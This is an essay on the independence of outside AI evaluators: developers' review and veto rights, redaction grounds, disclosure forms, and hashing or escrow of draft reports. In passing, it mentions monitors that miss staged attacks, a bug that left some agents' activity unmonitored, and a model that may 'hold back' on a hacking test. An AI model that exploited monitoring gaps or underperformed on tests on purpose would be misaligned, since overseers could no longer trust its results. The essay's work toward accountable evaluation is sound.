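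The checklist has a similar problem with conflicts of interest, according to Bak-Coleman (2026) in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. It includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. For an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, METR accurately answered no, although one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR apparently disclosed the talks to readers, since Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of its assessment, but the standard's question didn't require it to. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper.

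Bak-Coleman also points out that the condition on control mentions only the developer under assessment. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still let Goodfire assess OpenAI. The announcements don't show that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for a comparable case. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug can discuss a recommendation that affects that drug but can't vote on it.

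Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. That is true, but no checklist could remove that hope. A standard could still require evaluators to acknowledge it, as METR did in its Frontier Risk Report.

### Conditions for evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company. The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind AEF-1, responded on 18 September with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR and SecureBio.

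The letter is much more specific than AEF-1's line on control. Evaluators should "maintain full editorial control" and accept no "payment or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings". AI companies shouldn't own or govern evaluators, or have other significant business with them. Companies should limit the scope of nondisclosure agreements, let evaluators be open about their access and "the broader terms of the evaluation", and allow them to publish findings and evidence "subject only to a time-limited redaction process". Redactions should be made only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety.

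The word "only" rules out a veto. If the imaginary company with the faulty monitor had accepted these terms, it might have removed the figure of 30 missed attacks on security grounds, but it could not have removed the phrase "serious gaps". The time limit would also have stopped it from delaying the report with a slow review. However, the letter leaves open the number of days and who decides whether an interest is critical.

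The signatories also want protection against retaliation for unflattering conclusions, including secure funding and safeguards against lawsuits. Companies should encourage evaluators to say where their conclusions differ from those of other evaluators or the company's own staff. AI evaluations would then include something like the disagreements that the US Government Accountability Office prints in its reports.

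### Guidance from the developers' side

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, published its guidance in a 2025 report, a year before the letter. The report lists "independence of judgment" among the marks of an effective assessment, along with technical rigour and suitable expertise. It expects assessors to honour confidentiality agreements and would give them "only the minimum information necessary". But it has no rule on who may edit or veto an assessor's report, and it leaves "protocols for sharing findings" and sustainable funding for later work. The lack of a rule is understandable because the report describes members' practices and says it isn't prescribing standards, but a developer can follow the guidance in full and still keep whatever review rights it wants.

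The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes purposes for outside assessment that call for different publication terms. An outside expert may check a developer's own tests, apply independent methods, or add to the company's internal team. A biologist who helps a company design an internal test may have no reason to expect a public report. The company could still describe this work in a system card as third-party assessment, and readers might wrongly assume that the biologist had judged the model and been free to publish the result.

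OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators includes advice on drawing out a model's best performance, but it doesn't replace the contracts that evaluators sign. Evaluators can learn much more about what they may publish from the approval clause OpenAI published in 2025 than they could from a general commitment to trustworthy evaluation. A new clause would be the most convincing evidence that OpenAI now intends to review reports more narrowly.

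### What evaluators promise on their own account

SecureBio has made several of these ideas standing policy. It discloses in every public report whether it asked the company to cover the cost of the assessment or took no money. A developer can read the report before publication and identify confidential business information for removal, but has "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers "whether the redactions materially affect our assessment's conclusions".

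With that last promise, SecureBio commits to a redaction statement before it knows what the developer will want removed. An evaluator that decides case by case can quietly omit the statement when it would be awkward, but SecureBio would break a published rule by doing so. SecureBio also keeps a dated log of changes to the policy, so readers can check which rules applied to an earlier report.

Such a policy binds only the evaluator. If a developer's standard contract requires the developer's approval of the text, SecureBio has to negotiate a different clause, turn down the work or break its policy. SecureBio doesn't explicitly promise in its published principles to tell readers what rights the contract gave the developer. Readers therefore have to infer the contract's terms from the policy, which is reasonable if SecureBio keeps its word.

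Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would have evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly on the result. If the company in the running example had claimed that its monitor caught at least 90 of every 100 staged attacks, a result of 70 would show that the claim was false, which would be harder to dispute than a finding of "serious gaps". But the company could pass with the same result if it claimed only that the monitor caught at least half of attacks, so readers would need to know who chose the claim.

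### Proposals for a narrow redaction right

Charnock and colleagues make the fullest proposal for embedded evaluators. The evaluator and developer would agree terms before work began. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redactions were material to its conclusions. The developer would have a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for sensitive information to be removed, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluator could leave out information clearly outside the assessment's scope, provided this did not hide an important safety concern. The developer would publish a response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepted and reasons for declining the others.

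They prefer detailed reports to summaries partly because a summary can omit important details. For example, a developer could push to leave out a near miss because it caused no harm, even though it may reveal an important weakness. A detailed report could also set out the main terms of the engagement and explain how they limited the evaluator's access, independence or ability to report.

The paper's exit clause, by contrast, would let the developer block the findings, but not hide the engagement's purpose or dates. The authors accept that the clause might persuade more companies to take part. But they leave it out of their final recommendations and conclude elsewhere that evaluators need guarantees that developers cannot block publication. The clause is best understood as a concession for companies that would otherwise refuse to take part.

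Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed similar limits in 2026 when he committed the company to hosting evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, his proposal would let a developer redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not redact findings simply because they were unfavourable.

| Whose rule | What the developer may remove or have removed | Whom it binds |
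|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum | Material affecting critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it |
| SecureBio | Confidential business information, but not unfavourable results | SecureBio |
| Amodei | Security-sensitive, privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential information, but not merely unfavourable findings | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it |
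| California's SB 53 | Information whose removal is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law | Developers, for their own documents |

The widest of these grounds is Amodei's "commercially sensitive". News that a monitor missed 30 of 100 attacks would be commercially sensitive for any company that sells AI to banks. The ban on removing merely unfavourable findings should protect the figure, but almost every damaging finding is also bad for sales, so a company can call it commercially sensitive instead. The evaluators' letter is narrower because it covers only critical interests in intellectual property, and a failure rate is hard to describe as intellectual property. But the letter has no ground for legal privilege, which a company under investigation would probably insist on.

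These lists work well only if someone other than the developer applies them. Under Charnock and colleagues' plan, the evaluator would have editorial control and could refuse cuts that fell outside the agreed grounds. But an evaluator that depends on the company for access may still give way, as METR admitted doing to some extent when it set a high bar for contesting redactions.

### Formats for reporting the terms

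Better reporting would help even if the developer's rights stayed the same. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany an evaluation, covering the auditor's identity, the scope, methods, resources and access, the integrity of the process, and how the work was reviewed. Most of the reports examined in the paper left out important context, such as auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. Most regulations and frameworks also lacked guidance on rigorous reporting.

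A developer's power over the text would fit under the integrity of the process or under review. But an evaluator filling in the card might take "review" to mean that colleagues had checked its statistics, and could honestly complete the section without mentioning a developer's veto. A card would therefore need an explicit question about the developer's power over the text.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how rigorous an audit was. AAL-1 is an audit of a system over a limited period, and AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels would help readers distinguish a few days of testing from a long investigation with deep access, but they don't measure the developer's control over the published text. Because deeper access can give the developer more to block, readers should be more interested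 in its review rights when the assurance level is high.

### Would firm limits drive developers away?

Most of these proposals need companies to agree to them, and people who want the same transparency disagree about how much to demand. A developer that invites evaluators in takes risks that a more secretive rival avoids. The evaluators may discover misconduct, and their records may later come out in court. Charnock and colleagues give the example of the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. They warn that such risks could lead fewer developers to take part, or lead those that do to give less access.

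The best argument for accepting a developer's terms is that an assessment can reduce risk even if the public never reads it. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found a bug that left some of the agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. If METR had insisted on full editorial control before starting and Anthropic had refused, the bug might have lasted much longer. Accepting a developer's terms can also lead to better ones later, as it did for METR between its first pilots and the Frontier Risk Report.

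People who favour firm limits can answer that developers want credibility from evaluators too. An outside assessment provides it only if readers believe the assessor could have reported bad news. A company with a veto gets some of that credibility without the risk that bad news will be published. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

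Refusing to work with outside evaluators would also now be more embarrassing for a developer. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly committed to hosting evaluators, and Anthropic's Amodei has accepted that unfavourable findings should not be removed. A company would find it hard to argue that a limit is unacceptable when a competitor's chief executive proposed it. Charnock and colleagues are concerned about a chilling effect, but they conclude that developers will largely have to bear the risk of embarrassment because assessments are partly meant to find improprieties.

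An evaluator that insists on editorial control can lose work to one that doesn't, so firm limits are easier to maintain if all evaluators require the same minimum terms. But consultancies that haven't signed up to AEF-1 may offer developers more lenient terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. If accreditation depended on contract terms, and customers or regulators accepted only reports from accredited evaluators, the minimum terms could cover the whole market.

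The case for leniency is much stronger for letting developers redact reports than for letting them approve the wording. Developers have good reasons to fear losing trade secrets or legal privilege, and a right to redact on listed grounds can protect both. Readers should least trust approved reports from a company that would take part only if it could block an unflattering conclusion. Evaluators may still decide to accept a veto so that bugs inside such a company can be found and fixed, but they can ask the company to let them disclose the veto. Disclosing it reveals no company secrets, and it stops the public from mistaking an approved report for one the evaluator was free to publish.

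The argument about driving developers away is much weaker when assessment is compulsory. From 2028, large developers covered by the Illinois law won't be able to refuse an audit, so legislators won't need to offer them a say over the wording to get them to take part, though they will still have to protect the developers' secrets. Carly Tryens, whose work MINT summarises, argues that current rules require audits to be secure and private but include little guidance on how to achieve this. Tryens favours secure enclaves, which are controlled computing environments that offer a middle way between sharing everything and sharing nothing. An enclave could also let a second auditor examine the passages a company had removed and check the first auditor's statement that they didn't matter.

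## What a disclosure should contain, with a worked example

Evaluators rarely tell readers the terms on which they publish. *Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how well they explained who chose the auditors, what conflicts of interest the auditors had and what their contracts allowed. Only three scored above zero, all of them developers' own papers, and even those mostly described arrangements with the people who provided human scores for comparison. All seven reports by outside evaluators scored zero, including the joint British and American reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

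A report could score well by stating its terms clearly, even if the terms were poor. For instance, it could earn full marks for review by saying that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why. One expert interviewed for the paper attributed such gaps partly to lack of time, so a disclosure has to be short if evaluators are going to use it.

### The fields

| Field | What the evaluator states |
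|---|---|
| Texts covered | Every draft, summary and list of findings that the developer saw, with dates |
| Review rights | Each right the developer held, and the grounds for using it |
| Basis | Whether the limits on those rights are in the contract or only in an understanding |
| Reviewers | Which of the developer's departments read the text |
| Exit | Whether the developer could have left unannounced, and until when |
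| Changes | How many changes the developer requested, by type, and how many the evaluator made and refused |
| Materiality | Whether any removal was material, and who judged that |
| Dependence | Fees, free credit and access |
| Other restrictions | Whether anyone else, such as a government, could change or stop the text |
| Protection | Whether the developer could edit this disclosure |

The field for texts covered should start with the first text the developer saw. When METR reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research, it sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March 2026, a draft on 14 April and two versions of the review on 27 April. METR published the review on 8 May and wrote that there had been no redactions. That would still have been true if METR had dropped a criticism in early April after Anthropic argued against it. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers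 can see from the dates that Anthropic had six weeks to argue. The field should also include any summary, because many people read only that.

If a developer may review a draft, the disclosure should state the limits of that review. "Reviewed for accuracy" could mean that the developer checked a version number, or that it disputed whether the phrase "serious gaps" was accurate. UMass Chan Medical School, which assesses systems for use in clinical care, avoids this ambiguity in its published rules. An applicant may check a draft for factual accuracy about the system, its version, configuration and workflow, and the conditions of the assessment, but this review gives the applicant no control over the clinical ratings. An AI evaluator could use nearly the same wording.

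Where a contract and an understanding differ, the evaluator should state the contract first, because that is what the developer could have enforced. In the automated-research review, METR wrote that Anthropic's editorial control was "primarily" for redacting sensitive information, and then added that Anthropic also had a general power to veto publication. A reader who stopped after the first statement would have badly underestimated Anthropic's power.

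Naming the departments takes little effort and helps readers guess what kind of objection the developer was likely to raise. Security teams, for example, mostly worry about attackers, and communications teams about press coverage.

The exit field appears only in published reports, so it describes a power that the developer chose not to use. To learn about developers that left, readers need a figure from outside the report. Once a year, an evaluator could publish how many assessments it had begun and how many had led to a public report, without naming anyone. There are only a handful of large developers, so even these totals might let people guess who had left, and the evaluator might have to combine several years' totals.

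A full disclosure would give both the type and the number of changes, with separate counts for factual corrections, removals, additions, and changes to judgement or tone. In the Hugging Face report, METR named the kinds of edit it made after OpenAI's feedback but gave no numbers, so a reader can't tell whether it softened one heading or forty sentences. A full disclosure would also count the requests the evaluator refused. If an evaluator turned down four requests for a softer tone, for example, readers would learn what the developer wanted and that the evaluator could refuse. A developer could pad the list with requests it expected the evaluator to refuse, but padding would be easier to spot if the evaluator sorted the requests by type.

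An evaluator should name who judged whether the developer's cuts were material. In the Hugging Face report, METR made that judgment and explained more precisely than usual what its redaction statement was for. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on language to describe each cut where it occurred. For example, the report includes a footnote that OpenAI "redacted some quantitative detail for IP" and a bracketed placeholder for part of one AI agent's name. The statement at the top covered the possibility that OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe it. An evaluator that does the same can warn readers even when it can't agree with the developer on how to describe a particular cut.

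The dependence field should cover access and other resources as well as money. *Audit Cards* found that only seven of the 20 reports specified the auditors' resources, such as their level of access, computing power and time. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example because it lists what OpenAI provided: the final model and a version without its usual restrictions, access to the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding agent, and updated answers to METR's questionnaire. A reader can see that METR couldn't have bought most of this from anyone else. The field should also include fees, ideally with an amount. Disclosing a fee needn't imply wrongdoing, and Apollo Research argues that evaluators should receive fair pay.

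Readers tend to blame the developer for any omission, so an evaluator should say when someone else was responsible. METR left some search terms out of the Hugging Face report because they named outside services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident. A government could also impose a restriction and forbid the evaluator to mention it. An evaluator that normally writes "no government could restrict this text" could then signal the restriction by leaving the line out. Some internet companies have used this method, known as a warrant canary, to signal secret court orders, though it is uncertain how far courts would tolerate it.

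### Who can edit the disclosure

Suppose an evaluator discloses that the developer removed a material passage, but the contract lets the developer edit the whole document, and the developer deletes that sentence. The lines about departments, dates and fees are still true, but the disclosure now reads as if the evaluator had no complaints. How far readers can trust the other fields therefore depends on whether the developer could edit them.

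If the developer could edit the disclosure, readers should still believe the lines that embarrass the developer, because it had no reason to add them. But they should give little weight to a line such as "the developer removed nothing material", because the developer might have deleted any line that contradicted that claim.

A developer that can edit the disclosure can delete the sentence saying so. The developer would find it harder to make the evaluator deny this, because few evaluators would sign a plain falsehood. An evaluator can guard against such deletions by promising, in a standing policy, that every report will state whether the developer could edit the disclosure. Readers will then know to ask why if a report omits that statement.

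A veto over the report causes a different problem, because it also blocks any disclosure the report contains. If Anthropic had vetoed METR's review of its section on automated research, for example, readers would not have seen METR's statement about redactions either. Anthropic did let METR say publicly throughout the process that the review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared. An evaluator that has to accept a veto should ask for at least that permission, and preferably also for the right to publish the terms separately if the developer blocks the report.

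An evaluator could reveal a secret in the disclosure, so developers have an understandable reason to resist giving up control of it. A fixed form deals with most of this worry because it leaves little room for a trade secret. The two sides agree on the sentences that describe the terms, and leave blanks for dates, numbers and a choice from a short list of types of change. The developer can point out a wrong number, but it can't delete a line.

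The developer and evaluator should agree on the disclosure form before testing starts, when neither knows whether the results will be awkward, and leave blank only the numbers that have to wait for the results. At that point, the developer has little reason to object to the sentence "the developer could have blocked this report", because it describes a contract the developer has just signed. After a bad result, the same sentence looks like an accusation, and the developer has a reason to prefer something vaguer. Charnock and colleagues point out that cybersecurity testers and their clients already settle engagement letters and rules of engagement in advance.

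### A worked example

Imagine an evaluator tests whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks. In a draft report, the evaluator writes that the model broke into 18 of 40 simulated company networks and concludes that the model could give an attacker real help. The draft also includes an estimate of the computing power used to train the model, and this sentence: "An earlier version, which we tested in March, broke into 26."

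The developer makes three requests. First, it asks the evaluator to correct the figure of 18, saying that two successes were counted twice. The evaluator checks its logs, agrees and changes the figure to 16. Second, the developer asks the evaluator to remove the compute estimate, which it says is a trade secret. The evaluator removes the estimate because none of its findings depend on it.

The developer's last request is to delete the sentence about the earlier version. The evaluator objects because the fall from 26 to 16 might mean later training made the model worse at hacking, but it might also mean the model learned to refuse or hold back. In that case, someone who undid the later training could restore the higher score. But the contract gives the developer the final say over data on unreleased versions, so the evaluator deletes the sentence.

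A vague disclosure might read:

> The developer reviewed a draft of this report for accuracy and confidentiality. We made minor edits in response, which did not change our conclusions. We received no payment for this work.

The evaluator could defend every word. The edits affected one number and two short passages, and it still believes that the model could help an attacker. A full disclosure would read:

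> The developer saw this report and its summary on 2 June. Our contract let it point out errors and remove trade secrets or data on unreleased versions, but not otherwise change or block the text. Until 1 May, it could have withdrawn from the evaluation without a public announcement. Its legal and security teams requested three changes, and we made all three. We corrected one factual error. We removed one technical estimate, which we judge immaterial. We also removed one comparison over our objection, because we judge it material and it had increased our concern. We took no fee, but we used $60,000 of free credit and depended on the developer for access. Nobody else, including any government, could restrict this text. We agreed on the form of this statement before testing, and the developer could not edit it.

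A reader of the vague disclosure would take 16 out of 40 as the evaluator's whole view of the model. A reader of the full one learns that the evaluator had seen something that made it more worried and could not publish it, and should therefore find 16 less reassuring than it looks. That inference depends on the words "it increased our concern". Without them, the missing comparison could have been good news about the model, such as a rival's model scoring much higher.

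The vague disclosure also leaves readers unable to tell the developer's three requests apart, although one of them improved the report. Someone who learned only that the developer had got the headline figure lowered might suspect pressure. The full disclosure describes this change as a factual correction. The evaluator could also print both figures in the report, since a counting mistake isn't confidential.

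Only the full disclosure shows what the developer could have done. The developer could remove certain kinds of information but not a conclusion, and its right to withdraw without an announcement had ended a month before it saw the report. These limits reassure readers, so a developer that accepts fair terms benefits when the evaluator discloses those terms.

The reader still doesn't know what the missing comparison was. It might have been with an earlier version, a competitor's model or a human expert. The reader also has to trust the evaluator about the number of requests, the reason for the correction and the judgement that the estimate was immaterial.

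### Keeping a copy of the draft

An evaluator can make its disclosure checkable by leaving a record of the draft as it stood before the developer saw it. One way is to deposit the draft with a trusted party, such as a law firm or a university archive:

1. Before testing, the evaluator and the developer choose the depositary, sign a confidentiality agreement with it, and decide who may ask it to open the file and when.
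2. The evaluator sends the draft to the depositary just before sending it to the developer.
3. The depositary records the date and seals the file.
4. After publication, the evaluator deposits the final text and the developer's written requests.
5. If a dispute arises, or at random, the depositary compares the documents and announces whether the disclosure was accurate, without revealing what the developer removed.

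In the worked example, the depositary could confirm that there were three requests, that the argument did not use the compute estimate, and that the missing comparison was unfavourable to the developer. It could also disagree with the evaluator about what was material, which no reader of the public report can do.

A deposit wouldn't prove that the draft was correct, or that the evaluator had written it freely. An evaluator that expected the developer to object to "serious gaps" could have written "areas for improvement" in the deposited draft. The depositary would also have no record of any request the developer made by telephone, unless the evaluator wrote it down.

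Giving a depositary a copy of a sensitive document creates another copy that could be stolen, and a court might order the depositary to hand it over. Charnock and colleagues include escrow (storage with a third party) among the possible rules for evaluators' notes. They also suggest agreeing in advance what happens if a court demands information. For example, the evaluator could agree to tell the developer where the law allows and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. A depositary would need the same terms.

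The other method is to publish the draft's cryptographic hash, which is a kind of fingerprint for a file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string that people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to work backwards from the string to the file, or to create a second file with the same string. The evaluator would proceed as follows:

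1. It finishes the draft and adds a long random number to the file.
2. It computes the hash of the file.
3. Before sending the draft to the developer, it publishes the hash somewhere that records the date reliably, such as a public timestamping service.
4. It keeps the exact file, because even saving it in a new format would change the hash.
5. If anyone later questions the disclosure, it shows the file to an arbitrator, who computes the hash again and checks that the two strings match.

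The random number keeps a rival from recovering deleted text by guessing. Most of the draft will eventually be public, so a rival might guess that the evaluator had deleted a sentence giving an earlier version's score. If the rival could reconstruct the rest of the draft exactly, it could hash the draft with each of the 41 possible scores, from 0 to 40, until one matched. With a long random number in the file, the rival would have to guess that too, which is hopeless as long as the evaluator keeps it secret.

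A matching hash proves that this exact file existed by the date of publication, but not that the developer received it. The developer could settle this by signing a receipt that includes the hash. Without a receipt, a dishonest evaluator could hash one harsh draft and one mild draft, and later produce whichever suited it. The hash also doesn't reveal what the draft contained. Until someone is allowed to open the file, the hash only stops the evaluator from later passing off a different file as the one it hashed.

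If an arbitrator needs to see only one passage, the evaluator can hash each paragraph separately, with its own random number. The arbitrator could then check the sentence about the earlier version without seeing the compute estimate.

If an evaluator publishes a hash under a developer's name, people will infer that a new model is on its way, even though the hash itself is meaningless. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) puts both evaluation timelines and the developer's identity in the most restricted of six levels. An evaluator with such a policy should publish the hash without the developer's name, and explain which report it belongs to when the report comes out.

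Hashing is nearly free and doesn't require anyone to trust a depositary. A deposit costs more, but it lets someone outside the two organisations read the draft. The two methods also work well together, because a published hash would show whether the depositary had altered the file.

### Does disclosure make people more biased?

Some psychologists have a more basic objection, which is that advisers who have warned people about a conflict of interest may feel free to be more biased, and the people they warn may not correct for it enough. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. According to Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, they divided 146 students into advisers and estimators. The estimators had to judge the value of the money in six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers could handle each closed jar for as long as they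 liked, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. The estimator read the suggestion, looked at each jar for ten seconds and made a guess.

Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, as did some advisers. Other advisers earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told only some estimators about this conflict. Advisers with the conflict exaggerated more when the estimator knew about it. Estimators who knew discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that these advisers may have felt morally free to exaggerate because the estimator had been warned, and that they may have expected the estimator to discount whatever they wrote.

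*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports the same team's later experiments on these explanations. They found that disclosure backfires when people don't discount the advice enough, and that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side partly helped.

Some other laboratory experiments suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms can reduce or remove the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the positive findings, because disclosure tends to work best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. Real advisers are more often biased without meaning to be. Evaluators are probably similar, since an evaluator that softens a sentence to protect a relationship may sincerely think the softer version is fairer.

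Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews research on laws that make drug companies disclose their payments to doctors. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. A 2012 federal law had little effect on the average payment, and companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors. In states that posted the payments publicly, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

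These findings are a good reason not to treat disclosure as a substitute for limits on the developer's power. An evaluator shouldn't feel free to accept a veto because it has disclosed it. But the jar experiment is a weaker argument against the disclosure proposed here, because the estimators learned only that their adviser had a motive to exaggerate. They had to guess by how much. A reader of the full disclosure in the worked example learns that the evaluator removed a particular comparison, that it was material, and which way it pointed. The reader can then correct for the developer's influence much more easily than after a general warning.

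Disclosure might also help by changing what developers ask for. A communications team may ask for a softer tone less often if it knows the evaluator will publish the number of requests. It might also switch to hints over the phone, so the evaluator should count spoken requests too.

### Boilerplate, leaks and refusals

Any standard statement can become boilerplate, as the IMF's notice about deletions has. This matters less for the lines about terms, which should stay the same as long as the contract does. Repetition even helps there, since regular readers will notice when a familiar line changes. The risk is greater for the lines about what happened, because an evaluator that has written "nothing material" in twenty reports may write it in the next one without checking. Random checks by a depositary would discourage this. Evaluators also have limited time, and *Audit Cards* accepts that fuller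 reporting could burden smaller organisations, but a form with ten short answers would take less time than negotiating a new footnote for every report.

Developers may worry that the counts themselves will reveal secrets. If an evaluator says it removed six details about making a pathogen, a malicious reader learns that there are six things to look for. In a report on several unnamed companies, a count might help someone work out which company had the most to hide. The evaluator can use broad categories, give a range such as "one to five", or publish a single total for all the companies. A range should never include zero, because readers most need to know whether anything was removed. OpenAI allowed METR to mark cuts individually in a report on a serious security incident, so at least one developer has accepted disclosures that reveal more than a count would.

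A developer could refuse to let an evaluator publish any of this. Refusing to disclose a veto would now be hard to defend, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have allowed METR to tell readers that they could have blocked its work. METR also wrote, in a document that Anthropic could have vetoed, that it hopes to limit future publication reviews to redactions. Developers are more likely to resist publishing the requests that the evaluator refused, or giving up the power to edit the disclosure. If an evaluator has to choose, it should leave out the counts of requests and insist that the developer can't edit the disclosure, because readers will have more reason to trust what remains.

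### The least an evaluator should publish

A minimal disclosure should keep three things: the strongest power that anyone outside the evaluator held over the text, whether anything material is missing and in whose judgement, and whether the developer could edit the disclosure. For the worked example, that takes about 30 words:

> Nobody outside our organisation could block this report, but the developer could remove confidential information. It removed one comparison that we judge material. It could not edit this statement.

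The evaluator can put its fees, free credit and access arrangements on a permanent page, as long as the report links to it and the page covers that assessment. Departments, dates and counts are useful but can be omitted. The evaluator can also omit any unused exit right if it publishes yearly figures for assessments begun and reports published. The direction of a material removal is the first detail to add back if the contract allows it.

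Some evaluators will have to accept the developer's veto over everything they publish, including the disclosure. They can still ask to include the sentence "The developer had to approve this report, including this statement."
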